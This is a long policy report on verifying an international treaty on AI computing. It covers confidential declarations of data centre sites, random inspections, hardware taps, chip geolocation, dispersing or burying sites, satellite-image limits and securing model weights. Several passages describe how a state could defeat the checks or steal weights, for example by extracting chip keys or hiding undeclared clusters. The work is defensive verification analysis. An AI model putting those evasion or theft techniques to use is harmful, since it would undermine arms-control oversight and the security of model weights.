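A hash function may also turn out to be weak. Researchers eventually found two documents with the same code under SHA-1, a once common function, as specialists had expected for years. A state that could do this could prepare two versions of an entry in its declaration with the same code, then reveal whichever suited it. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions so that the result is secure if any one of them is. This would also let each government choose a function it trusts.

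### Is the list complete?

The escrow stops a state from changing its list, but the list may have been false from the start. A state that left out a hall of 5,000 chips would still compute a valid code.

The full map makes an omission easier to expose. If the rival suspects a building, it names the square and the state must open that entry. Inspectors visit if the entry shows no site, but the two sides can postpone the visit if it shows one. The state cannot add the building after learning of the rival's suspicion, so a state that expects its rival to have good intelligence has a reason to declare everything at the outset. However, nobody tests a square without a prior suspicion, so finding undeclared sites still depends on satellites, sales records and informants.

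The rival could also misuse these questions by asking about hundreds of industrial estates to map the declared sites without sending an inspector. An agreement would need to limit questions, as the draft AI treaty limits challenge inspections. It would also need a rule for campuses that cover many squares. Without that rule, an owner could declare one corner and deny the rest.

Checking the sites that are on the list is easier if the inspecting side chooses them at random. Suppose 4 of 40 entries give false chip counts, and the inspectors visit 10 of the 40. The chance that they miss all four is

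(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

so they have about a 70% chance of finding at least one. With 20 visits the chance rises to about 95%. If only one entry were false, 10 visits would find it a quarter of the time.

Philippe and colleagues note that the declaring state might prefer to choose the order, starting with well-known or less sensitive sites. In this example it could then show 36 honest sites before inspectors reached a false one, and inspectors would learn very little about the rest from the first 35 successful visits. A compromise would be to open the large known campuses first and then draw lots among the others. So that neither side has to trust the other to draw fairly, each can commit to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers, and the sum decides which site comes next.

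### A list that changes every day

Buildings stay in place, but owners move and replace the chips inside them. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) extends the sealed list to assets that change. In its scheme, each warhead has a "passport", a chain of sealed records, one for each movement, repair or change of status. Each record contains the code of the one before it, so a government that rewrote an old record would break the chain.

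The government sends each record with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The proof might show that a warhead went only to a permitted kind of place and that the journey took a permitted time. At agreed intervals, the other side can ask to see particular fields, such as the location, without seeing others, such as staff names. The team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

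On a rented server, each proof took about 37 minutes to prepare, and the other side could check it in under 25 milliseconds. If a campus with 100,000 chips replaced 14 a day, one such server could prepare the day's proofs in about nine hours. This is only a rough guide, because the rules for chips would differ from those for warheads, but the proofs seem to need little computing. In principle, a state could use the same kind of proof to show that the chip counts in its sealed entries added up to a published national total. An overseer could then compare that total with sales records before anyone unsealed an address.

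The proofs show that the records follow the rules, but not that they are true. Perry relies on governments having strong reasons to know where their warheads are, and on a second, fake set of books being risky to maintain. A cloud company has much less reason to notice a few dozen missing chips, and a state could keep an undeclared cluster out of the database. The timing of the records can also reveal which building they belong to. If lorries leave a building on the same afternoon that a batch of new records arrives, an analyst with satellite pictures can guess that the two are connected.

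### Missiles among shelters

A state can also let its rival count something without telling it where each item is. Around 1980 the United States planned to move 200 MX nuclear missiles among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah, with 23 shelters for each missile. Soviet planners would not have known which shelter was occupied, so to be sure of destroying one missile they would have had to hit all 23. The United States would also have opened shelters so that Soviet satellites could confirm it was not hiding extra missiles in the empty ones. President Reagan abandoned the plan in 1981.

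The count did little lasting damage to the secret, because the crews could move the missile again afterwards. An AI cluster is much harder to move, because technicians would have to dismantle and rebuild it each time. Decoy halls would also be expensive. Suppose a state wanted to hide 10,000 H100s, worth about $310 million, in one of 23 identical halls. Each hall would need about 14 megawatts of power and cooling. At roughly $10 million a megawatt to build, the 22 empty halls would cost about $3.1 billion, ten times the value of the chips. The owner would also have to heat the empty halls, wasting about 308 megawatts, or thermal satellites could show which one was working.

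The method might suit chips in storage, because a crate of spare servers uses no power. Inspectors could open every warehouse in a group on the same day and count the crates, and the owner could then shuffle the crates among the warehouses. But the draft treaty's rules on notifying and watching every move would reveal where the crates went. An agreement would have to give up either the secret shuffling or the monitoring of moves.

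For operating clusters, moving the work is more practical than moving the chips. If a state had ten similar declared campuses with fast links between them, it could shift its most important training run from one to another. Its rival could count the chips at all ten and still not know which to attack to stop that run. Moving the run would make no difference to a rival determined to destroy all the chips.

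### Watching the chips without reading the data

Checking a limit on training requires evidence of what the chips do. Baker and colleagues consider this evidence more sensitive than a list of data centres, because it includes model weights, training data and code. They accept that an enemy could use the list to choose targets, but suggest that deterrence and physical shielding could reduce the risk.

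One option is attestation by the AI chips themselves. A chip would start only with approved system software, and would use a secret key to sign a certificate identifying the code and data that produced a given model or answer. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties supply encrypted data to a program they have both approved, so that neither sees the other's data. The UK AI Security Institute has tried some of this technology in a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy organisation OpenMined.

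A government being checked owns the chips that supply the evidence, so it can take one into a laboratory, attack it for months, and use the attack elsewhere once it works. Much weaker attackers have broken security chips. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke one of Intel's with a laptop in 2020. Makers usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon after the chip is sold, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

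The alternative is to attach separate devices, which engineers can make simpler and both governments can examine. A network tap records a sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and analysts compare the sample with what the declared job should have produced. Manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware next to the chips for taps to cover every link between them. Taps also cannot read encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the key.

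Sensors for power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions reveal less. An overseer uses them to estimate the chips' total work, then checks whether the declared jobs account for it. If those jobs seem to have run too slowly or used too much power, the owner may also have been running undeclared jobs. The estimates have a margin of error, and at a large site even a small margin is a lot of computing. At a campus of 100,000 H100s, a 5% error could hide the work of 5,000 chips. Running at 40% of their peak speed, those chips could reach the draft treaty's banned level of 10^24 operations in about six days.

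Taps and sensors alone cannot show that the owner's description of a job is true. To test the description, the overseer reruns randomly chosen parts of the job on other computers and checks whether the results match. Those computers handle the owner's real weights and data, so the owner must be sure that they leak nothing, and the overseer must be sure that the test results are not faked.

A mutually verified data centre is meant to let an overseer check a site without learning more than the check needs. In what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, the overseer supplies and operates the machines, while the owner controls the room around them. The owner's guards search people as they leave, limit the traffic on the cables, and may line the room with metal to block radio signals. The cluster can therefore take in a great deal of information while releasing only a verdict. One scheme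 that Harack and colleagues describe depends on such a centre, and they rate it favourably on the assumption of five years of serious effort.

If several companies or countries shared one such centre, it would hold samples of everyone's most valuable work, and intelligence services would want to get in. Each owner would also have to send its model weights out of its own building. Putting a centre at each site would keep the weights there, but there would be more centres to guard.

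### Keeping the data inside the building

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, takes the second course. It assumes that the owner and the overseer are rival governments with the best hackers in the world, and that neither will ever trust a chip the other has made, even after inspecting it. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon without changing its layout, which makes the sabotage hard to see under a microscope.

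The checking would work as follows.

1. A tap on the cable into a group of servers hashes all the traffic that passes, and sends out only the codes.
2. A glass splitter in the outgoing fibre gives the owner an identical copy of the codes. The owner hashes its own record of the traffic and confirms that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. The overseer stores the codes and later picks some at random. The owner must then feed the matching data into a sealed room inside the same building.
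4. Three small clusters in that room run the sampled work again and check it against the rules. The owner trusts one of them, the overseer another, and a third party the last.
5. The clusters compare their results. If they agree, a short verdict leaves the room, again with a copy for each side.

A hostile device could try to hide a message in the timing or colour of the light in the fibre. The owner therefore converts the signal to electricity and back, and chooses when to send it on. A device could still pass on a single bit by failing on purpose, so the two sides would agree on how many failures to tolerate before they investigate. Both sides need to trust only simple optical parts, such as the splitter, which is little more than fused glass.

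Random sampling keeps the number of checks down. If 3,000 checks turn up nothing wrong, the overseer can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the work broke the rules, however many chips the owner has. In a fleet of 200,000 H100s, 0.1% is about 200 chips, which would need nearly five months to reach the draft treaty's banned level. The checks would therefore almost certainly catch a large secret training run, but they might miss a small one spread over months.

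Zero-knowledge proofs may one day replace the sealed room by letting the owner prove that a job followed the rules without showing it to any foreign machine. For now they are slow. One system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. By the draft's calculation, 100 chips could still produce about 11,000 such proofs a day, enough for a useful sample, but proofs for the largest models would take far more computation.

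Readers who commented on the draft raised two serious objections. The first is that inference (running a finished model) is much easier to re-run exactly than training, where every step depends on the ones before it. The author agreed that these are very different problems and suggested starting with inference, and auditing finished models until methods for training are ready. But the draft treaties restrict training. An overseer could partly check compliance by confirming that the chips had spent nearly all their time on inference, which would leave little capacity for a hidden training run.

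The other objection is that the system covers only servers the owner has enrolled. If it makes work slower or more expensive, owners will want to run their most important jobs on undeclared chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* leaves chip tracking to other measures.

The design also does not hide the site. The overseer's equipment sits in the building, with cameras or guards to protect it, and inspectors return to examine the cables. The design might appeal to an owner who mainly fears theft of its model weights, but it would not help one who fears a missile, because the rival must know the site's address.

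### Where is this chip?

Measuring signal delay, by contrast, can show roughly where a chip is without an inspector going there, but reveals little about what the chip is doing. A server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable question, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. The chip can delay its reply but can't send it early, because it can't predict the question. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives one millisecond after the question was sent, the chip is at most 100 kilometres from the server.

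A circle with a radius of 100 kilometres is about the size of Belgium. Cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delays, so the circle is often several hundred kilometres wide. Querying the chip from several servers can narrow the area. But locating the chip to within a kilometre would require the unexplained delay to be under about 10 microseconds, and it varies by more than that on ordinary long-distance connections.

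That precision is usually enough to show that a chip sold to a customer in Texas has not gone to another continent, but not that it has stayed in the declared building. It would also be less reliable near a border. For an owner worried about attack, the imprecision is an advantage, because an area the size of Belgium is too large to target with missiles. An agreement could preserve it by limiting how many servers may query each chip. However, a chip stops replying when it is switched off. If thousands in one area stopped replying at once after an air strike, an attacker with access to the results would learn that it had hit the right building.

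In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, considers delay the most promising basis for such checks. It thinks that chip makers could add them through software alone, and that a system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. However, IAPS is concerned with smugglers, and a government would try harder to defeat the checks. Scher and Thiergart consider the chip's secret key the main weakness. A government that extracted the key could leave a small computer with a copy of it near the server and move the real chip anywhere. They note that H100s already contain such a key, but that nobody outside Nvidia knows how well the company has protected it.

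### How soon, and how safe from tampering?

Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that secure checks built into chips were at least two years away. Those two years have passed, but Baker and colleagues thought in 2025 that neither the current generation of AI chips nor the next was likely to have robust security features. Scher and Thiergart also described a secure processor fitted beside existing chips, inside a case that would disable the chip if anyone opened the case. They expected this to take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

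| Method | What the overseer receives | Readiness | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed list | one code, then entries in stages | ordinary software; warhead version at prototype stage | the hash function is sound and inspectors can visit |
| Location check by delay | a rough area for each chip | near future, according to IAPS | nobody extracts the chip's key |
| Attestation by AI chips | signed certificates | at least two years from late 2024 | the design, factory and key all resist a state |
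| Secure processor beside the chip | signed reports | two to three years from late 2024 | nobody can open the case undetected |
| Mutually verified data centre | verdicts on re-run work | within five years of serious effort | each side can secure its part of the building |
| Low-trust taps and sealed room | codes and verdicts | a design with untested parts | guards see everyone who touches the equipment |

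Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections can often replace technology that does not yet exist. The more a government objects to inspections, the longer it would have to wait for an agreement, because more of that technology would have to be developed first.

Devices don't have to be unbreakable if their owner wants to cheat in secret. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes what cryptographers call a covert adversary, who will cheat only if the expected gain exceeds the expected harm from being caught. Such an owner has to defeat the taps, the seals and the guards every time, because the overseer needs only one clear detection. A system built on this assumption does not protect against a government that has decided to leave the agreement and locks the inspectors out.

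Checking also depends on the overseer recognising when a failed check means cheating. A code that fails to match might mean cheating, a software fault or a stray particle that flipped a bit in memory. If one honest check in a thousand failed, an overseer making 3,000 checks a day would get about three false alarms, and real cheating could go unnoticed among them. Harmless faults should disappear when the overseer repeats the check or takes a larger sample from the same servers. The two sides could therefore agree in advance that a failure leads first to more sampling, then to a physical inspection, and only after that to an accusation.

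## When does dispersing, burying or disguising a site help?

An owner who fears an attack can hide a site's location, disguise its purpose, spread the equipment over several sites, or harden a known site. Hiding and disguise work only while the attacker doesn't know where the site is or what it is for, so a leaked declaration can make them useless within a day. Dispersal and hardening keep most of their value after a leak, because the attacker must still strike each site separately and get through any physical protection.

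| Measure | Theft of weights | Sabotage | Bombing | Main cost | Effect on inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the location | little help | helps while outsiders don't know where to go | helps small sites until someone finds them | few staff and suppliers, limited size | no visits unless the owner declares the site |
| Disguise the function | little help | some help | helps if the attacker picks targets by type | a cover story that fits the power use and heat | outside checks become unreliable |
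| Spread the equipment | may make it worse | each incident stops less work, but there are more doors to guard | helps if the attacker has few weapons | duplicate power, cooling and guards | many more visits |
| Harden a known site | little help without network security | keeps intruders out | stops drones better than heavy bombs | concrete, air defences, delay | same number of visits, but satellites may see less |

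These measures do little to stop someone from copying model weights over the network. Dispersal can even help a thief if the owner keeps a working copy of the model at every site.

Decoys are a poor way to disguise data centres. Analysts may study a dummy data centre for years, whereas a pilot may have only a minute to judge a dummy tank. Empty halls with real power and cooling could cost several times as much as the chips they protect, as the comparison with the MX missile shelters showed. It would be cheaper to put dummy cooling units beside the real ones on a known campus, so that some drones hit the wrong equipment, but this would not fool an attacker with a thermal camera for long.

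### The Emirates' new plan

The United Arab Emirates has considered most of these measures for one project, a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE, the cluster that Iran threatened in its April video, is the campus's first phase. Emirati officials began reviewing the plans soon after Iran started firing at the Gulf states. In September 2026 Reuters spoke to six people familiar with the project, and four said the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country, according to the report in The Straits Times.

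The network might include underground halls. Two of the sources said that officials were considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as military data. Most of the country is flat desert, but the northern and north-eastern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah have mountains. The redesign also includes jamming equipment and interceptors for drones and missiles. Blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling are likely too.

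G42, which leads the project, told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. That could be consistent with the reported changes, because the first phase, which will cost $30 billion and draw one gigawatt, is expected to go ahead with some added protection from air attack, while the other four gigawatts would move elsewhere. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule.

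Later reports have not settled the matter. Warner (2026) wrote in *UAE infrastructure moves underground* that parts of Dubai's new airport might also go underground. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described a single five-gigawatt campus, with the first 200 megawatts due to start running in 2026. So the network is best treated as a plan that unnamed sources have described but the government has not announced.

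The new plan would not hide much. If the UAE split the remaining four gigawatts evenly among 20 sites, each would draw 200 megawatts, enough for about 143,000 H100-equivalents, and a site that large is hard to hide. Getting each site down to 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about 286 sites. Dispersal among 20 sites would, however, limit the loss from one successful strike to a twentieth of the chips.

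Dispersal also makes air defence harder. The original campus would have been roughly five kilometres on each side, and a single group of short-range interceptors might protect most of it. With twenty sites, the UAE would need a group for each or have to leave some undefended.

The mountain halls would be the most troublesome part for an overseer, because they would hold military secrets that inspectors are not supposed to see and satellites could not look inside. The UAE could make an agreement much easier by keeping chips that can train large models out of those halls.

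### What burial costs and what it protects

The public estimates for underground data centres come largely from Larry Hall, who owns Survival Condo, a Kansas company that sells bunker space. Hall said that a new data centre in an underground bunker built to survive nuclear attack costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as a new building above ground. He expected construction to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. Building in the Middle East could cost more, depending on the terrain.

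Hall has a commercial interest in these figures, and most of his clients want something smaller than an average data centre, so his estimates may be a poor guide to the cost of protecting one that draws hundreds of megawatts. The cheapest facility his firm has priced was an existing bunker of 54,000 square feet for $45 million, or about $830 per square foot. Protection against drones doesn't require a nuclear shelter, and a thick roof above ground would presumably cost less.

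Even so, the construction itself seems affordable. Data centres have averaged about 100,000 square feet, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At Hall's prices, burying one would add at least $100 million. That minimum would be about a third of the value of the chips if the building held 10,000 H100s at the 2025 price, or about 6% if denser racks let it hold 50,000. These sums leave out power and cooling, which are harder to provide underground. The delay may be a bigger deterrent, because a developer that waits an extra year for its building falls behind rivals whose chips are already running.

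Burying a site protects its chips better than its ability to keep running, because an attacker can still cut the cables or wreck the cooling plant. But the owner can replace a cooling plant in months, and may never be able to replace the chips if it is under export controls.

Hardening a building above ground takes more than strengthening the roof. The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres also cut their power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused further water damage. An owner could limit water damage fairly cheaply by dividing a hall into sealed compartments, so that water released on a fire in one doesn't reach the others.

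Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in other regions. This works for customer records and model weights but not for computing capacity, because an operator can't copy 100,000 chips.

### Would a protective roof break the treaty?

The law of war permits camouflage and decoys as ruses, but arms control treaties have been stricter about concealment. In SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, both signed in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to use deliberate concealment to impede national technical means. *Article X* of the draft superintelligence treaty copies that promise, forbidding "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means", and also forbids members to interfere with each other's satellites and sensors.

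The 1972 agreements did not require either side to change its existing construction practices. The draft has no such exemption, and Article X does not define "deliberate". Both omissions would cause arguments like the one over American missile silos in the 1970s. American crews put shelters over Minuteman silos while strengthening the silos, and said the shelters kept off the weather. The Soviet Union complained that the shelters hid the work from its satellites, and in 1977 the United States made the shelters smaller.

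Later treaties set different rules. SALT II, which the two governments signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, banned any shelter over a silo that impeded verification, whatever the reason for building it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed shelters with movable roofs at certain Soviet bases, but the United States could ask the Soviet Union up to six times a year to open the roofs and display the missiles to satellites. New START, as noted earlier, exempted covers at missile bases and shelters against the weather.

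Applied to AI sites, the ban would treat protective structures very differently.

A stronger roof should be lawful, because every finished data centre already has a roof that hides its racks and a thicker one conceals nothing more. Netting over the cooling units is harder to judge. Owners may want it as protection against drones, but dense netting would also prevent analysts from counting the fans. Owners could use an open mesh, or let inspectors record the equipment before the net goes up.

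An underground hall would probably comply if the owner declared it and admitted inspectors, but satellite images could not show whether the owner later extended it. Inspectors would therefore need to visit during construction and return later to compare the hall with the original plans. Hiding a cluster in an undeclared tunnel would break the duty to register it, and probably the concealment ban too.

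Decoys are the hardest to reconcile with the rule because they are meant to mislead outside observers. A state could tell the inspectorate which halls were real, and the decoys would then deceive only third parties such as thieves and armed groups. But a rival government with a representative on the inspectorate might find out too. If it did not, it would be monitoring the wrong buildings by satellite, which Article X seems meant to prevent.

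Strong transmitters on the ground can spoil radar satellite images, so air-defence jammers like the UAE's might lead to a complaint of interference even if the owner meant them only to jam drones.

Pictures alone often cannot show what a structure is for. A caption in Al Jazeera's *US satellite firm Planet Labs announces blackout on war on Iran images* describes a February 2026 satellite image of a new roof over a building destroyed in an earlier attack at Iran's Isfahan nuclear site. Iran might have wanted to keep out the rain, protect a repair crew or hide what it was recovering from the rubble. A useful exemption for AI sites would therefore depend more on inspectors' access than on the owner's intentions. The owner could build any protection against drones if it gave notice, showed inspectors what was underneath and let them return on request.

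### More sites, more inspections

The draft treaty asks states to concentrate their chips in a few places, whereas an owner who wanted them to survive a bombing campaign would spread them out. Suppose a state has a million H100-equivalents and inspectors visit every site four times a year. Ten campuses would require 40 visits a year. Spreading the same chips over 200 sites of 5,000 each would require 800, in addition to any search for undeclared buildings.

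Inspectors could visit a random sample instead. If ten of the 200 sites had false declarations, 40 random visits would have about a 90% chance of reaching at least one of them. If only one declaration were false, the chance would be 20%, and that site's 5,000 chips could complete a banned training run within a week. Cameras and seals could replace some of the visits, but somebody would have to install and maintain them in 200 buildings.

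A possible compromise is to let owners disperse or harden their sites if they declare all of them in confidence. The table uses invented numbers to test this compromise. A state has 200,000 H100-equivalents, either at two well-known campuses or at 20 small sites of equal size. An enemy can get ten missiles through the defences. It takes five missiles to destroy a campus and one to destroy a small site. The enemy has found six of the 20 small sites through its own intelligence work.

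| Arrangement | Declared sites to inspect | Chips lost if the list stays secret | Chips lost if the list leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two known campuses | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 undeclared sites | 0 | 30% | no list to leak |
| 20 sites declared in confidence | 20 | 30% | 50% |

Because of the leak, the state loses another fifth of its chips, which is serious, but it keeps half of them. With two campuses it would lose everything, however well it guarded the list. A government worried about bombing should therefore usually prefer dispersed sites that it declares to concentrated sites that it tries to keep secret. Dispersed sites that it declared to nobody would be safer still, and no arrangement that allows inspection can protect the state as well.

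The result depends on who is attacking. An enemy with 20 missiles and the full list could destroy every site, and a superpower would have far more than 20. In an agreement between the United States and China, confidentiality would therefore protect the sites only from weaker enemies.

Supporters of leaving sites exposed, such as Hendrycks and colleagues, might accept that outcome. If there were a moderate number of declared sites above ground, a superpower could still destroy them all, while a regional power such as Iran could destroy only some. But the superpower would have to attack 20 places instead of two, which would kill more people and be more likely to start a war.

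Deep burial fits the compromise less well. It makes every site harder to disable, so a rival that relies on the threat of disabling sites would want something in return, such as a joint off-switch. Burial can also look like preparation for breaking the agreement, as it did at Fordow, and this gives an attacker a stronger motive. If a state does bury a declared site, its shaft positions are the details most worth keeping out of the written declaration, as the strike on Fordow showed.

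### Limits on satellite pictures

During the Iran war, governments also tried to deny attackers information by restricting pictures of whole regions. On 6 March 2026 Planet Labs, an American company that can photograph most of the world's land every day, began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. It soon lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that on 4 April the company began indefinitely withholding images taken from 8 March onward, because the US government had asked all suppliers to do so voluntarily. Its competitor Vantor also tightened its controls but told CJR that it had received no explicit request from Washington.

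American satellite companies need a government licence, and since 1992 the licences have let officials make a company withhold images on national security grounds. The US government has never formally used this power. In October 2001 the Pentagon instead bought all the available time over Afghanistan on the only commercial satellite with sharp enough pictures.

It is unclear whether the 2026 limits were continuous. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet had restored its Middle East images. But on 30 November Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) described limits that also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, and NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) described them as current on 2 December. Planet may have tightened its rules again after American forces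 resumed operations against Iran in July.

The European Union delayed its free Sentinel images too. Bellingcat found that pictures of Gaza, Israel and part of the West Bank had appeared about 24 hours later than usual since 28 March, according to Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026). The European Commission confirmed on 5 November that it was restricting some images but would not say where. In July the EU had published a decision to delay images of the Gulf of Oman at Washington's request, but declared it void two weeks later, Digi24's *CE limitează accesul la imaginile din satelit* reported.

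These limits mostly deprived journalists, researchers and aid organisations of images. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used American companies' pictures. Iran had bought a Chinese-built satellite in September 2024, and Revolutionary Guard commanders pointed it at American bases, according to leaked documents described in Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit*. China's foreign ministry rejects reports linking Chinese commercial satellites to Iranian strikes. During the blackout Iran published its own pictures of more than a hundred strikes, and *The Washington Post* used them to count 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, quoted in *'It probably will start a precedent'*, thought withholding the images affected the American public's understanding more than the battlefield.

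Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation, told CJR that a two-week delay was enough to stop an enemy using the pictures for targeting, and he doubted that the indefinite hold added anything. His point applies to soldiers and aircraft, which move, but an attacker can target a data centre using a picture from before the war. Delaying new pictures would at most stop the attacker from quickly checking whether a strike had worked.

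Short delays in releasing satellite images would not hurt an AI overseer much either, since a large site takes many months to build. But an indefinite blackout would let an owner build or extend a hall while only the major governments could look. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) relays a warning from *The New York Times* that the limits on imagery already hinder the monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme.

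Article X would not prevent such a blackout. It protects only the satellites and sensors that member states operate themselves, so a government could still ask a private company to withhold pictures. The United States and China could still watch each other, but a smaller member that buys its pictures could no longer check what either had declared. The drafters could close this gap by requiring members to keep images of AI sites on sale, with a delay of no more than two weeks in wartime.

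## Should the places where model weights are stored be declared?

Satellite pictures cannot show where a company keeps a copy of its model. A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is a 2-terabyte file that fits on one drive and gives off no heat signature. Anyone with access can copy it without changing the original. An inspector who finds a weight file therefore cannot rule out copies elsewhere, whereas 10,000 chips counted in one hall cannot also be in another.

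Counting chips would not reliably expose the other copies. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the full model needs at least 25 of them to run. But *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) warns that a thief could take only four bits of each weight and still have a model that performs decently. That version takes up 500 gigabytes and fits in one server with eight H100s. The draft superintelligence treaty would require registration only for clusters of more than 16. Such a server could handle only a few users, but that may be enough for someone who wants to study or misuse the model.

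An agreement that requires a state to delete a dangerous model, or to run it only under supervision, depends on knowing where the copies of the weights are stored. This information isn't needed for an agreement that only caps the number of chips.

### Five levels of protection

RAND interviewed about thirty experts and sorted defences for model weights into five security levels, by the type of attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. RAND offers the limits on outgoing data at levels 3 and 4 as examples, and experts disagreed about whether such limits work.

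| Level | Attacker it should stop | Places and copies | Outgoing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs | mostly ordinary cloud data centres | no cap |
| 2 | professional hackers looking for easy targets | servers only, never laptops; some copies may be untracked | no cap |
| 3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | a few centrally managed locations; at most 20 people can make copies | 1% of the weights' size a year, for users running their own code |
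| 4 | most operations by leading state hackers | physically separate setups, from one device to a whole data centre | 5% of the weights' size a year, over all connections |
| 5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | a completely isolated network, or special sealed hardware | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |

RAND's overview does not include keeping the location of model weights secret among its measures. The closest measure is at level 4, where the owner should treat details of the security system as sensitive and discuss them only in secure places. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet reach level 5.

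An industry task force has since begun working out what level 5 would require of a building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, borrows from the American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The rooms would have continuous walls, no windows unless safety codes require them, shielding against radio signals, and double doors that admit one person at a time. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times. These rules are designed for a building whose location an attacker may know.

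Thiergart and colleagues would confine each "weight enclave", the zone where machines can read the weights, to a single facility. An owner could have several enclaves but could not link them directly by network, and would have to move large files between them on encrypted drives. An owner that had dispersed its chips for fear of missiles might therefore be unable to train one model across all its sites. The couriers carrying the drives would also learn the enclaves' addresses.

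An owner can hide a vault where weights are stored, but not the weights that customers are using, because those must be in the memory of the machines running the model. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in memory, points out that developers run finished models on rented chips, in shared data centres and across many regions. If each working copy of the 2-terabyte model occupied four servers with eight H100s each, a campus of 100,000 H100s could hold 3,125 copies.

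Keeping a vault secret therefore protects only the reserve copies of the weights. Those copies matter as backups if the campuses are bombed, but a thief who found the vault too well guarded could try to steal the weights from the machines that run the model.

### What a declaration could achieve

A declaration could include a hash of the weight file, which would serve as the model's fingerprint. If the overseer had tested a model in March, it could check in September that the stored file was still the same. Scher and Thiergart consider this check essential to testing a rival's models, since the rival could otherwise submit a harmless model and run another. Hashing 2 terabytes of weights would take about 33 minutes if the machine read a gigabyte a second. The owner could share the hash freely, because nobody could recover the weights from it by guessing.

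A match proves that two files are the same, but the fingerprint has a serious weakness because changing even a single weight, or rounding every weight to four bits, produces a completely different code. An owner could therefore keep a slightly altered copy in the next room, and an inspector who compared only fingerprints would not recognise it as the same model.

A record of authorised copies would help more with honest mistakes than with cheating. At RAND's security level 3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy of the weights, and the owner must record it. An overseer could read that record and ask to see each copy.

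The best-known leaks suggest why such a record matters. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had given copies to researchers and Mistral to early customers, and the files spread from those outsiders. A record would have narrowed the list of suspects, though it could not have brought the files back.

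*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, though theft by copying is easy to miss.

Declarations might miss some copies of the weights. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, but expected this to become rarer. Declaring weights would also leave out the know-how behind them, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats as a separate problem because some of it can leak in a brief conversation.

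Naming a custodian would give the overseer someone to hold responsible, and inspecting the store would show whether the weights were actually protected. Scher and Thiergart suggest that if weights could not leave a data centre, an overseer could monitor every running copy by watching that data centre closely. This would work only if nobody had taken a copy out before the protection was in place.

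### Theft over a network and theft from a building

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights. An attacker can use many of them remotely, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software, without knowing where the weights are stored.

Seven of the 38 attack vectors RAND lists involve unauthorised physical access, from planting a small device to an armed break-in. RAND's examples include masked robbers who raided a shared data centre in Chicago in 2007, which had been robbed before. An address also helps someone who wants to rent the room next door and measure electromagnetic emissions, which can reveal encryption keys, or someone recruiting insiders who wants to find out who works there and which of them have debts. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* adds that attackers can tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation, but they need to know which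 deliveries are going to the site.

Encrypting stored weights makes them less worth stealing. RAND recommends it even at level 1, and burglars who took an encrypted drive could not read the 2 terabytes on it without the key. A declaration should therefore leave out the location of the keys, which is more sensitive than the location of the drive. A working server usually holds the weights unencrypted while its chips use them, so an attacker there might gain more by planting a device than by stealing the machine.

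A secret address matters most for the stores best defended against theft over the network. Suppose, using invented figures, that a store faces a 4% yearly risk of network theft and a 0.5% risk of physical theft, and that a leaked address triples the physical risk. The leak raises the total from 4.5% to 5.5%, an increase of less than a quarter. If the owner first cuts the network risk to 0.2% by isolating the store, the same leak raises the total from 0.7% to 1.7%, more than doubling it. Once an owner closes the remote routes, most of the remaining risk comes from people who can reach the building.

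### Slowing the file down

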